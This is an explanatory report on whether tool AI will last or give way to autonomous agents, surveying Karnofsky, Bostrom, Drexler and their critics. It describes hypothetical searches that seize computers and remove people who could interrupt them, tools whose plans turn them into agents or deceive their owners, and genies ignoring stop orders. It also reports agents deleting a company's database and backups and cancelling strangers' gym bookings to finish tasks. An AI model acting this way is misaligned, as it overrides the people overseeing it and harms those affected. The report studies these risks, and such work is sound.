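# Is Tool AI a Lasting Arrangement or a Short Stage Before Autonomous AI?

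## What counts as tool AI, and what it would mean for it to last

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that supports human decisions and pursues no aims of its own. The standard example is a navigation app, which works out the best way to the airport but leaves the driver to decide whether to go that way. Agent AI instead acts on its own conclusions. Since the early 2010s, writers on AI safety have argued over whether people could build very powerful AI as a tool and keep it that way. The appeal is that people can refuse the advice of a system that only informs them. The main doubt is whether tool AI would last, because agents may be more useful and tools may start to behave like agents as they grow more capable.

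Much of the argument draws on two works. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that tools may only seem safe. The engineer K. Eric Drexler replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI can take the form of a growing collection of services "in which agency is optional". Bostrom and Drexler define tools differently, though, and neither definition quite matches that of the person who popularised the idea.

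### Display the plan or carry it out

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed tool AI in 2012 when he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small organisation worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people in all intellectual work. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters.

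In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that the institute's staff seemed to assume an AGI would have a utility function, a single score that it tries to maximize. He objected that ordinary software does not work like this. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the one with the best score. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no overall score that it could raise by tricking anyone.

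Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a pair of two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. The agent executes A. The calculation can be identical in both, so a programmer who can separate it from the second step can always choose to display the result. Karnofsky's example was Watson, the computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered aloud, in "agent mode", but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

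Under Karnofsky's definition, a tool takes no action. It also has no "want", so there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. An advice-only system, which produces information or plans and leaves any action to a person, meets the first condition by definition. That it also wants nothing is a separate claim, which his critics challenged directly.

He also allowed that a tool might collect extra data through a small set of safe actions, and that its makers might remove particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Any single change like this is probably harmless, but many of them could turn an adviser into a system that does a lot unsupervised, without anyone deciding to build an agent.

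### Four types of superintelligence, and services

Bostrom sorts possible superintelligences, systems far beyond human ability, into four types:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives.
- A tool is a system whose designers did not build it to show goal-directed behaviour.

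Bostrom defines a tool as a system without goals, which doesn't rule out its taking actions. His oracle only answers questions, but it may well have goals. Karnofsky had complained that the institute's writings portrayed oracles this way, as agents "trapped in a box". Bostrom also thinks that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions may begin to behave like an agent even if its designers didn't intend it to, which would make the tool, his fourth type, hard to keep separate from the others.

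Drexler analyses AI in terms of the jobs it does rather than as a mind. Contributors to the wiki at LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, summarise his notion of an AI service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". His favourite example is translation, where the system receives a text and the task ends once it has produced the translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but Drexler argues that optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus all of that knowledge on the translation.

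A service may also take actions. Drexler's scheme includes "stable, task-oriented AI agents", and in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that agents "are not central, they are products". He distinguishes these from open-ended agents, which pursue broad aims over an unlimited period. The "AGI agent" he argues against is an open-ended agent that also modifies itself.

Almost any instruction can sound finite, so "bounded" needs a clear test. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives one. A bounded task fits inside a limited region of space and time, takes limited effort, and is then complete. The outcome must also not keep improving, by the system's own measure, as the system puts in more effort. "Fix this bug" passes, but "Make this program as fast as possible" does not, because the system could always try to make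 the program slightly faster.

LessWrong contributors describe a genie as an AI that follows orders of limited scope. In Drexler's terms that makes it a service, but Karnofsky would call it an agent because it carries out the orders. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a genie and still disagree about whether it is tool AI.

### Three things "tool-like" can mean

People who call a system tool-like may mean that it has no goals, that it takes no action without approval, or that it does only bounded tasks. These properties often go together in familiar software, which is probably why one word has covered all three.

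In *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace (2014) separated goals from approval by placing his types on two axes: how goal-directed the AI is, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. Her test case was an "autonomous tool", an unsupervised program with no goals that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate, engaging science books without pushing towards any particular outcome. She thought such programs plausible only for a limited range of tasks, because a machine that does not direct itself usually needs a person to direct it. Drexler's boundedness adds a third axis, since a system with a goal and no supervisor can still stop when the job is done.

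A coding assistant can pass through all of these. In its simplest form, it suggests the next line, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. That keypress is an approval step, a point where a person must accept an AI's proposal before it takes effect. The task ends with the line, and there is no reason to think the assistant has any aim beyond it, so it counts as a tool in every sense.

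Suppose the programmer now gives the assistant a bug report and the entire project. The assistant reads the files, edits a dozen of them, runs the tests, and keeps editing until they pass. It has become a bounded-task agent, meaning it acts over many steps without approval of each one, but only to finish an assigned job. Drexler would still count it as a service. Whether it acts without approval depends on where the approval step comes. If the edits wait in a separate copy until the programmer accepts them, a person still decides what reaches customers, even though hundreds of smaller steps went unexamined. That is no longer true if the assistant publishes the fix itself.

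It is harder to judge whether the assistant has goals of its own. When one approach fails, it tries another, which looks like pursuing a goal. But the goal arguably belongs to the programmer and lapses when the job ends. The definition of tool AI used here doesn't count such a goal as the system's own, though someone watching the assistant work could not always tell the difference.

Finally, the company tells the assistant to keep improving its software and lets it choose what to build. This task has no end, so the assistant is now an open-ended agent. The company could still require a manager to approve each project before work begins.

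| What the assistant does | No goals of its own? | No action without approval? | Only bounded tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits a project, and a person accepts the result | Disputed | For the result, not for each step | Yes |
| Edits a project and publishes it | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Chooses projects, and a person signs off on each | Doubtful | For each project, not for each step | No |
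| Chooses projects and carries them out | No | No | No |

The middle rows matter most to the question of how long tool AI will last, because whether "tools" are lasting or vanishing can depend on which column is used.

None of the three properties guarantees safety. Approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the approver understands the plan. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) points out that a very capable system's plan to cure all diseases will be a long list of commands to type, laboratories to fund and emails to send. The person deciding therefore has to rely on the system's summary, and a badly chosen standard for summaries could do as much damage as an agent. An everyday example of this reliance is a programmer who accepts ten thousand changed lines of code after reading a one-paragraph summary.

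Giving an AI a bounded task limits what it is asked to do, but not how it does it. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes a company's AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted the company's database along with every backup. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Both agents finished the task they had been given. These cases are evidence that agents with bounded tasks can do harm, but not that open-ended agents have replaced them.

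### What lasting would mean

In this report, a tool period is the time during which tool AI is the main way people use powerful AI, so one laboratory running one open-ended agent would not end it.

Such a period could last for two different reasons. The first is that nobody gains by leaving it, which makes it self-sustaining. Drivers keep to the agreed side of the road for the same reason, with little need for police. Drexler's position implies something similar for AI services, since he holds that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services already supply.

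Under enforced stability, developers would gain by building autonomous AI, so tool AI lasts only while rules, agreements or technical limits stop them, much as a quota stops fishing boats from catching more. Aguirre (2025) calls for this kind of stability in *Keep the Future Human*, urging humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Karnofsky came close to the same position in 2012. When people argued that rival teams would build agents anyway in a race for power, he answered that, even if so, the appropriate remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

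Proof that agents earn far more than tools would badly weaken the case for self-sustaining stability. It would also make enforcement harder and give more people a reason to cheat, but it would not show that enforcement must fail.

A tool period could also end without anyone choosing to end it. Grace suggested investigating how likely Bostrom's types are to turn into one another, and how likely an attempt to build one type is to produce another. If tools become agents by accident, a lack of incentive to build agents offers no protection, and a ban helps only if inspectors can recognise the change.

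Whether the world stays safe after a tool period ends is a separate question from how long the period lasts. Drexler expects that AGI agents, if they come, will probably emerge in a world that already has general services at a superintelligent level, which people could use for defence. If he is right, a fairly short tool period might be long enough. A long one might still go badly. Drexler lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of services, and Bostrom notes that even a perfectly obedient oracle would give its operator immense power.

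If tool AI means AI whose actions a person approves first, the end of the tool period can be judged mostly by measuring how many consequential actions still get that approval. These include publishing code, moving money and sending messages. The period would be over once most of them took effect without an approval step. The measure would overstate human oversight if people were approving everything unread, so it would help to know how often reviewers reject or change what they see.

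If tool AI means AI that does bounded tasks, whether a system qualifies depends on whether its job has an end, a budget and a deadline, and on who sets the next job. A job that takes a month is still bounded if it has a clear end. The tool AI period would be over once powerful AI ran mainly under standing instructions and chose its own tasks. However, one AI could assign bounded tasks to others indefinitely, so that each worker counts as a service while the whole system never stops. Drexler denies that a system of services is equivalent to a single utility-maximising agent, and he may be right, but an observer would still need to trace where the tasks come from.

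The no-goals meaning is the hardest to check. Showing that a tool period had ended in this sense would take evidence that the main systems in ordinary use repeatedly steered towards outcomes nobody had assigned, across unrelated tasks, and worked around people who got in the way. A single strange incident would not be enough, because a badly worded instruction can produce much the same behaviour. A tool period could therefore end some time before anyone could show that it had.

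## Bostrom's argument that powerful tools can behave like agents

Chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) includes a few pages on how tools might become agents by accident. Bostrom's main concern there is safety, and he compares tools with oracles, genies and sovereigns as ways of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Why a useful tool would need powerful search

Bostrom first considers the hope that people could build software that simply does what they programmed it to do. All software, even dangerous software, does this in a trivial sense, because its code determines its behaviour. If the hope is instead that software will do what its programmers intended, ordinary programs fail all the time. People can live with these failures because the programs are too limited to do enormous damage, so ordinary software is a poor model for a safe superintelligence.

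He allows one possible exception, for software connected to very powerful equipment or to the people who control it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American missile strike. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had no goals and only supplied information, but it could have helped start a nuclear war if Petrov had believed the warning.

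Writing a separate program for every job would also avoid the problem, but Bostrom considers this infeasible because a modern economy contains too many kinds of work, and some of the jobs would change before the programmers finished. Software that could learn new tasks, and even discover tasks that need doing, would have a great advantage. Drexler disputes this step, arguing that a growing collection of services could perform the same range of tasks.

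A general system might still lack ambition. Excel adds a column of numbers with no preference about how people use the total, and Bostrom asks why an oracle could not produce plans in the same way. His answer depends on how programmers would get such a system to work.

In traditional programming, a programmer has to understand a task well enough to write out the steps. Machine learning relaxes that requirement. In Bostrom's example, a simple spam filter adjusts the weights on features of an email, while a more advanced one discovers new features. A still more sophisticated filter might reason about the contents of the message. In the extreme case, the programmer writes only a formal test of success, and the AI searches for a solution that passes it.

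*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes planning and reasoning in similar terms, as the search for a good strategy, solution or explanation among a vast number of possibilities. It also treats learning as a search for a function that does well at a training objective, such as predicting how a text continues. On this view, a modern AI system involves search both when developers train it and when it works on a problem.

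Bostrom accepts that weak searches behave like tools for all practical purposes. He argues that the danger begins when a search becomes powerful and general enough to amount to general intelligence.

### A harmful answer, or a harmful way of finding one

The search may find a solution that passes the test but nobody would want. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. In his example, a system turns the planet into paperclips because that was the first solution it found that passed its test. An oracle would only report the solution, but a user who carried it out could end up with the same result.

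Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the user might notice the flaw first, depending on how understandable the plan is and which of its effects the oracle points out. A separate program could inspect the plan, but to inspect every kind of plan it would have to be another superintelligent oracle, which people would also have to trust. Several oracles could check each other's work, though they might all miss the flaw if they shared a faulty definition of success. Grace adds in *Superintelligence 15* that a preview may not help if the AI is wrong about its user's values and does not know how it is wrong, because it will not know what to point out.

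Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A mechanical procedure can verify a mathematical proof, even one that no person could have discovered. Bostrom thinks even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for problems of this kind. Plans for acting in the world can rarely be checked this way.

Harm could also come from the search itself, before it produces an answer. A sophisticated search needs managing, so the software may start by planning which areas to explore first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computers. Bostrom imagines it looking for a plan with a high enough chance of finding a solution in the time allowed. One such plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. If the software carried out that plan, the result could be catastrophic, even though the user had asked only for an answer.

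Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action and then displays it, which assumes that the calculation has no important effects of its own. That assumption fails in Bostrom's scenario, because the software takes harmful actions while it is still calculating, before the user can approve or reject the final answer. Giving the software a bounded task, such as one with a deadline, wouldn't necessarily help, because a deadline would make extra computers useful.

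These two dangers have different implications for how long tool AI lasts. A system that has no goals and takes no action can still produce a disastrous plan, which makes it an unsafe tool. But a system that acquires computers to help with its search is no longer a tool under the no-goals and approval meanings, even if its designers still call it one.

In 2014, Bostrom thought existing programs were far too weak to do this. He guessed that a machine would need a model of the world about as rich as a normal adult's before it could conceive of the necessary plans. He was judging the software of the time, so his view is no reason to feel reassured about later systems.

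He also suggests that if agent-like behaviour may emerge anyway, it could be better to build an agent on purpose. Developers could keep its values separate from its beliefs, so they would know where to look for the criteria behind its choices. Developers who took this advice would leave the tool period deliberately, for safety. But the advantage depends on a clean separation, which a neural network trained on examples does not automatically have.

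### The evolved circuits

Bostrom cites evolvable hardware as evidence that searches find unforeseen solutions. In this field, an evolutionary algorithm generates circuit designs, tests each one on a real reconfigurable chip, and produces new designs from those that score best.

The informatics researcher Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, he used a chip with only 100 logic gates and left out the clock that normally keeps a circuit's parts in step. He had an algorithm search for a design, starting from fifty random strings of ones and zeros. Bostrom reports that it found a circuit that worked without a clock, and that a human engineer would have needed one roughly ten to a hundred times larger. Some of the necessary components had no connection to the input or output, and contributed through side effects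 that engineers would normally consider a nuisance, such as electromagnetic coupling.

In another experiment, Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. They didn't provide a capacitor, which seemed indispensable, but the algorithm produced a solution anyway. Bostrom says the researchers at first concluded it "should not work". According to How We Get to Next's *Animals vs Robots*, they eventually worked out that the algorithm had built a radio. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial that picked up signals from nearby computers, and the transistors amplified those signals.

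Other evolved circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring the board or whether someone had connected a soldering iron to the laboratory's power supply. Bostrom also describes a researcher who bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The beetles became less fertile and took longer to develop, but they also ate each other more often.

These results are good evidence that a search can pass its test in ways its designers did not imagine. The radio is especially striking because it relied on equipment outside the experiment. But the evolutionary algorithm kept generating and scoring designs as programmed. It did not plan its own work or acquire computers. The circuits therefore support Bostrom's claim about harmful answers much better than his claim that a search may adopt harmful plans of its own. For the second claim, he gives an argument and a hypothetical case.

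### Turning one type into another

Even if searches stayed well behaved, people could use one of Bostrom's types of AI to do the work of another. Someone with an oracle can ask it for the easiest way to carry out a command and then follow its instructions, which gives much the same result as having a genie. The oracle could also write the source code for a genie.

Restricting the oracle to yes-or-no answers would only slow this down. The user could ask whether the first symbol in the genie's binary code is a zero, then the second, and so on. A one-megabyte program has 8 million symbols. A person asking one question a second would need about three months, but a simple script could do it much faster.

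Genies and sovereigns are also hard to distinguish. A genie that can predict its next command gains little by waiting for it, and a sovereign could have the goal of doing whatever its makers would have told a genie to do. Bostrom concludes that the real difference between oracles, genies and sovereigns is the safety precautions that each allows. For example, operators can seal off an oracle from the outside world, but not a genie, because it has to act there.

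If tools were easy to convert into agents, a tool period would be fragile because developers could end it without another research breakthrough. If it lasted only because nobody gained by building agents, a modest new incentive might end it. A rule limiting developers to tool AI would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector could find an oracle unchanged while its user ran an agent from code the oracle had written.

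Although a tool can be converted into an agent, Bostrom thinks that bypassing the human intermediary would add too little speed and convenience to justify giving up the stronger ways of containing an oracle. Grace was less confident, noting that humans may be slow and rare compared with AI. Conversion also works in the other direction, since a genie that receives only questions behaves like an oracle. If agents caused trouble, people could go back to tools, as long as the agents still obeyed. But Bostrom warns that a genie might ignore an order to stop if carrying out its existing command had become its final goal.

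### A plan that uses the tool as an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend that it be turned into an agent. Suppose its job is to find the best plan for achieving a goal with the resources its owner controls, such as energy, money and social power. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable one. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it, and this plan becomes better as the tool gets smarter.

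The recommendation might be less obvious than that. A complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or involve copying the tool's software into an agent. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong regards as an indirect form of agency. Despite the title of his post, none of this requires the tool to want anything. He had already written in *Tools versus agents* that an AI may have no preferences and still produce plans that favour particular future uses of it.

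A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a more everyday example. A machine has one module for solving type-A problems and another for type-B problems. Its owner asks it to solve a type-A problem as cheaply as possible, so it sells the type-B module on eBay to reduce the cost. The owner may need that module tomorrow but did not say so in the request.

Another commenter objected that a person can tell a tool to do a finite job and stop. For example, an agent that made paperclips forever would break an instruction to make a million and stop. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, exactly as instructed, and the plan could still create an agent. The objector still disagreed, pointing out that Google Maps doesn't respond to a request for directions to Tunbridge Wells with a route to Timbuktu.

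The example is fair for Google Maps, which only compares routes. Armstrong's argument applies to a tool that compares plans of every kind, including plans for what to do with the tool. Even then, it is unclear how often conversion into an agent would rank highest. A commenter defending the argument said it was certainly true in a toy situation, but that finding out how far it generalised to the real world would be a much longer project.

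The approval step also remains, because a person has to carry out the plan. The argument is therefore a problem for a tool period if people follow plans they do not understand, or plans they understand and approve of.

### Good plans, persuasive messages and goals

Armstrong added that a tool might conceal the real purpose of such a plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. Grace answers worries of this kind by arguing that a tool can search for good plans without searching for persuasive messages.

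Suppose plan A would produce 1,000 paperclips if the owner carried it out, but sounds so bad that there is only a 10% chance the owner will do so. Plan B would produce 500, and there is a 90% chance that the owner will accept it. A tool that scores plans by what they would produce if carried out ranks A higher. If the tool instead scores messages by their expected effect on the world, it ranks B higher, since 0.9 × 500 is 450 and 0.1 × 1,000 is 100. But a misleading description of plan A would score 900 if leaving out the alarming parts raised the chance of acceptance to 90%.

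Deception can raise the score only when the tool scores messages. Grace admits that people might still overlook something terrible in a plan, but the plan would not be designed to hide it. "Turn the tool into an agent" could still score highly as a plan, so her reply does not refute Armstrong's main argument. But the owner would be more likely to recognise an undisguised proposal and be able to refuse it.

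It is less clear that developers build AI the way Grace recommends. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, developers train current general-purpose AI mainly to predict text and to give answers that human raters will like. Training for answers that raters like seems closer to scoring messages than to scoring plans.

Grace also questioned whether a powerful tool has to search for plans. It could instead describe the likely consequences of a plan its user already had in mind. Such a tool would select descriptions for their accuracy, not for their effect on the world.

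A broader objection is that a search is not a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had earlier argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals, because it must decide what to learn and pick out good answers from all the possible responses. Grace quotes this passage in *Superintelligence 15*. But the argument uses "goal" very broadly. A pocket calculator also produces one right answer out of countless wrong ones, and nobody expects it to try to acquire more computers.

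*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by behaviour. A chess program shows agency if it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and the definition doesn't require that it "wants" to win. By this standard a chess program is an agent, but it only chooses between chess moves. For Bostrom's scenario to occur, the search would have to consider actions in the wider world, and the software would need a way to carry them out.

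Designers could try to prevent both. Bostrom suggests giving an oracle a stored snapshot of the internet and a fixed number of computational steps. But he worries that a rule about which resources the system may use could fail if the system came to understand the world in very different terms from its designers, much as scientists abandoned phlogiston.

It would also help if people could see what a search was doing. Anyone who pauses an ordinary constraint solver halfway through can work out its next steps, but neural networks are much harder to read. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that a text predictor like GPT-3, an early large language model, could be doing something like planning as it writes, and that its output might not reveal this. Although a search is different from a goal, developers may not be able to tell whether they have trained a system that only searches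 or one that has a goal.

### What the argument implies about time

Bostrom does not say how long a tool period would last. That it would be short is an inference from his argument, and it depends on how quickly search becomes powerful. He writes that tools versatile enough to replace superintelligent agents "may need" extremely powerful search and planning, from which agent-like behaviour "may arise". If AI progress stalled before that point, tools could last for decades without contradicting him. A member of Grace's reading group guessed that people might use tool AI for only about ten years.

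Bostrom gives one reason to expect the change to come quickly. Automating software development would be very valuable, and an AI that could do it might also be able to improve itself rapidly. That would shorten the time between a useful tool and a dangerous search, although we could not use it to predict a date.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the stronger claim that tools "naturally evolve toward agency", because complex tasks require AI to optimise on its own under uncertainty. It also describes selection pressure favouring AI that pursues an outcome, such as higher customer satisfaction, over AI that carries out a specific instruction, such as sending an email. In Bostrom's account, agent-like behaviour appears in software that people meant to keep as a tool. Under selection pressure, by contrast, people choose agents because agents are more useful to them, which could end the tool period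 even if Bostrom is wrong about search.

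## Drexler's argument that AI services come first and weaken the case for agents

Drexler disputes the idea that people would choose agents because agents are more useful. Parts of his *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, respond directly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services that is generally intelligent as a whole, though no single machine has to be. The collection is general because it includes services that build new ones whenever someone needs a job done that the existing ones can't do.

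Drexler argues that AI services leave little reason to build open-ended agents, which is a reason to expect tool AI to last. He expects people to build such agents anyway, but he also argues that services could prepare the world for them. That would make it less worrying if tool AI doesn't last.

Drexler had taken a similar position in his earlier field, nanotechnology, which he promoted as a way to manufacture things with atomic precision rather than as self-replicating machines. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler several times, points out the parallel in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019).

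### Better AI without a self-improving machine

In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Writers on AI risk usually pictured this as a single system improving itself. Drexler accepts that an explosion could happen but thinks it would not require such a system.

If AI will eventually be able to speed up every kind of human work, it will be able to speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. Each improvement then helps researchers make the next one, even if no machine ever rewrites its own code.

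AI research consists of fairly separate jobs, such as designing training algorithms, developing benchmarks, searching for better network structures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017, researchers were already using automated search to find better network structures and training rules, although people still had to decide what the search would cover. Drexler expects that as the tools take on more of the work, people will spend less time on technical details and more on describing what they want and judging the results.

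Drexler thinks the self-improving machine seems natural because people picture AI as a person, and people learn as they work. Software doesn't have to, since a company can train a system and then release a version that learns nothing further. His example is self-driving cars, at a time when Tesla was making about 100,000 cars a year with the necessary hardware. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and a company can pool what they record, train a better driver centrally and send it to all of them. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

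Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who exchanged emails with Drexler about the report, agreed that learning can be separated from doing but doubted that this would make dangerous learning visible. A system might keep learning after its release. In Shah's example, an AI that planned to engineer a pandemic wouldn't need to practise and fail. It could read genetics textbooks until it was confident that its plan would work, and people might not notice.

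Drexler's claim that services come first depends on the order in which AI gains abilities. In the usual disaster story, a system becomes good at improving AI and then uses that ability to acquire the skills it needs to seize power. Its developers would therefore have a system that was very good at building AI before it could take over the world, and they could use that system to build services instead.

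Drexler writes that services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. The words in brackets turn part of the forecast into advice. He says that his model both describes how people develop AI and recommends that they continue in the same way.

Ngo agrees with Drexler that services will come first. He expects them to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly all of those jobs. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as a person does.

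Drexler's argument doesn't imply that the period before agents would be long. He thinks basic AI research could run very fast with little human involvement, since a better training algorithm changes nothing outside the laboratory until someone builds a product with it. He would focus human guidance on the products. A world of AI services could therefore have its own intelligence explosion, and the tool period might see enormous technical progress but last only a few years.

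### What an agent would add

Drexler considers two reasons people might think AGI agents are unavoidable. AI that improves AI might turn into an agent, or agents might be so valuable that people could hardly resist building them. If separate services can automate research, improving AI doesn't require an agent, so only the second reason remains.

People want AI for what it can do, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. None of these jobs needs every ability an AI could have. But people keep wanting new things done, so they also need a way to add abilities. In Drexler's model, a customer would go to a set of development services, which would take the customer's requirements, suggest designs, build and test the new system, then monitor and improve it. The customer would get a system for the new job without anyone building a machine that could do every job.

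Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in "artificial general intelligence." He therefore says that anyone who thinks an agent could do something services could not either misunderstands the model or believes it is unworkable. But even if services can do everything by definition, critics can still ask whether they would do it as well or as cheaply as an agent.

Drexler replies that an agent would have to do all the same work internally. Putting AI development and coordination inside one machine would make them harder to inspect without making them simpler. With separate services, developers can test each part, compare rival designs, and use one system to look for flaws in another's work.

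Drexler also expects efficiency to keep services on task, because a component that has to do its job with as little computing as possible will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Bostrom's runaway search had reason to acquire more computing, since extra computers helped it finish. Drexler's point therefore holds only if developers penalise a system for the resources it uses, including any it acquires along the way.

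If Drexler is right, a tool period built on bounded tasks would sustain itself, but people wouldn't necessarily approve everything AI does. His services include agents that perform bounded tasks, and although he expects leaders to keep control of long-term strategy, he thinks competition will lead people to hand many faster decisions to AI. His model is therefore consistent with a world in which these agents do most of the work without an approval step.

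### Curing cancer as many separate jobs

Drexler tests his argument on curing cancer, a job so broad that it might seem to need an agent. He takes the example from Soares, another writer on AI safety, who imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. With that goal, the system could still steal resources, kidnap people to experiment on, or build robotic laboratories at the expense of the rest of life on Earth.

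Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one system to learn. Developing even a single diagnostic test or treatment requires many kinds of expertise. Scientists develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems. Managers decide which proposals to fund, and competitors and reviewers criticise them. Physicians treat patients, while regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the work. AI could take over the technical and managerial jobs separately.

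Suppose one AI service designs a drug. Another predicts its side effects, a rival service checks that prediction for mistakes, and a fourth explains what the proposed trial would mean for the patients. A review board then decides whether to approve the trial. None of these services has the goal of curing cancer, so none has a reason to harm people in order to achieve it.

Drexler treats human oversight as part of tasks such as funding, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment, where ethics, laws and institutional rules already call for people to supervise. AI could make their supervision more effective. A model that predicts what people would object to could pick out the proposals that most need a person's attention, and expert AI advisers could help patients and doctors make better decisions.

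The resulting system would be tool-like because each service has a bounded task and people approve the steps that could hurt someone. However, medicine has many of these approval steps because the law requires them, so the example is better evidence for stability enforced by law than for Drexler's claim about incentives. A less regulated field, such as software development, might not keep the approval steps.

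Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in debates about AI safety, doubted that bounded tasks would make even the research safe. Shah had suggested dividing a long project into two bounded jobs. A planner would think for an hour and produce a plan, and an executor would carry out the next step. Dai asked why a time limit would stop the planner from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere.

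Shah admitted he had put his point badly. He said the dangerous aims could still appear, but in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought that would be easier to deal with, though he could not say exactly why. One advantage is that a person can read a plan and reject it. Dai replied that someone in a hurry to build an agent could leave out the version for human readers and have the planner write directly for the executor.

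This is another form of the harmful answer Bostrom describes. Dividing up the work doesn't remove it, but does give people more places to check for it. Whether they check depends on how long the checks take and who loses out from the delay.

### Can services match a single system?

Ngo doubts that difficult work can be divided so neatly among separate services. To write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them that came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

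Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part of an AI does, though he doesn't object to the AI having separate parts. His reason is that people aren't clever enough to find the best arrangement. Developers often get better results from end-to-end training, in which one system learns a whole task from raw input to final result and works out its own internal steps. Ngo adds that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would too, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as an agent.

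Drexler told Shah that end-to-end training works best on narrow tasks, while general ability covers many tasks with different inputs and results. For example, knowing organic synthesis has few direct connections with knowing ancient Greek. He expected a set of focused skills to be easier to train than one system that did everything, and more reliable because developers could reuse each skill in many settings.

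Shah accepted that a structured set of services would cope better with unfamiliar conditions. But he thought each task had a threshold of data, computing power and model size above which a single system would perform better. Services would usually do better below that threshold. Harder tasks would have higher thresholds, so as developers acquired more data and computing power and built larger models, single systems would take over one task after another. Services would still do the tasks that were most complex at the time. Shah expected this pattern to continue until AI was slightly beyond human level, and declined to guess what would happen after that.

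On this view, the shift away from services is gradual, and the tool period may not end on any particular day. But Shah also separated two questions that people often confuse: whether a system is a single opaque whole or a set of parts that people can understand, and whether it pursues long-term goals. He thought a single opaque system might still specialise in a bounded task and so remain a tool in Drexler's sense. The lack of visible parts would matter mainly for safety, because developers would have fewer places to inspect or restrict the system.

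Ngo worried more about the system that coordinates the others, deciding which services to use for a new job and how to combine them. To do this for large projects, a service would need a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps almost unlimited time to carry out complex plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

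Companies might also create an open-ended agent by removing people from a system of services. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI recommends or the way another carries it out. The company no longer needs the executive, so it combines the services into one system and tells it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

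That agreement makes the gap between them smaller than their descriptions suggest. Every service in Ngo's company might have a bounded task, and the company might never have trained an AGI agent, but its owners give it the open-ended goal. Drexler's argument about incentives does not show that owners would refuse to set such a goal, particularly if they thought it would make them richer.

Ngo concludes that the services model may be good for the early steps towards AGI but is worse for the period that worries him most. He expects people will eventually be able to build unified agents with unlimited goals, and these will overtake services because they have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves. Gwern likewise predicts in his essay on tool AI that agents will outcompete tools. Shah answers part of that argument by noting that some services could specialise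 in improving others, so a collection of services could keep getting better at thinking without becoming an agent.

### Why Drexler expects agents anyway

Drexler writes that AGI agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". Services that can build almost any kind of AI could presumably build an agent, so progress in services makes agents easier to build. Many people have also long wanted to create AGI, whether or not it offers better value than services.

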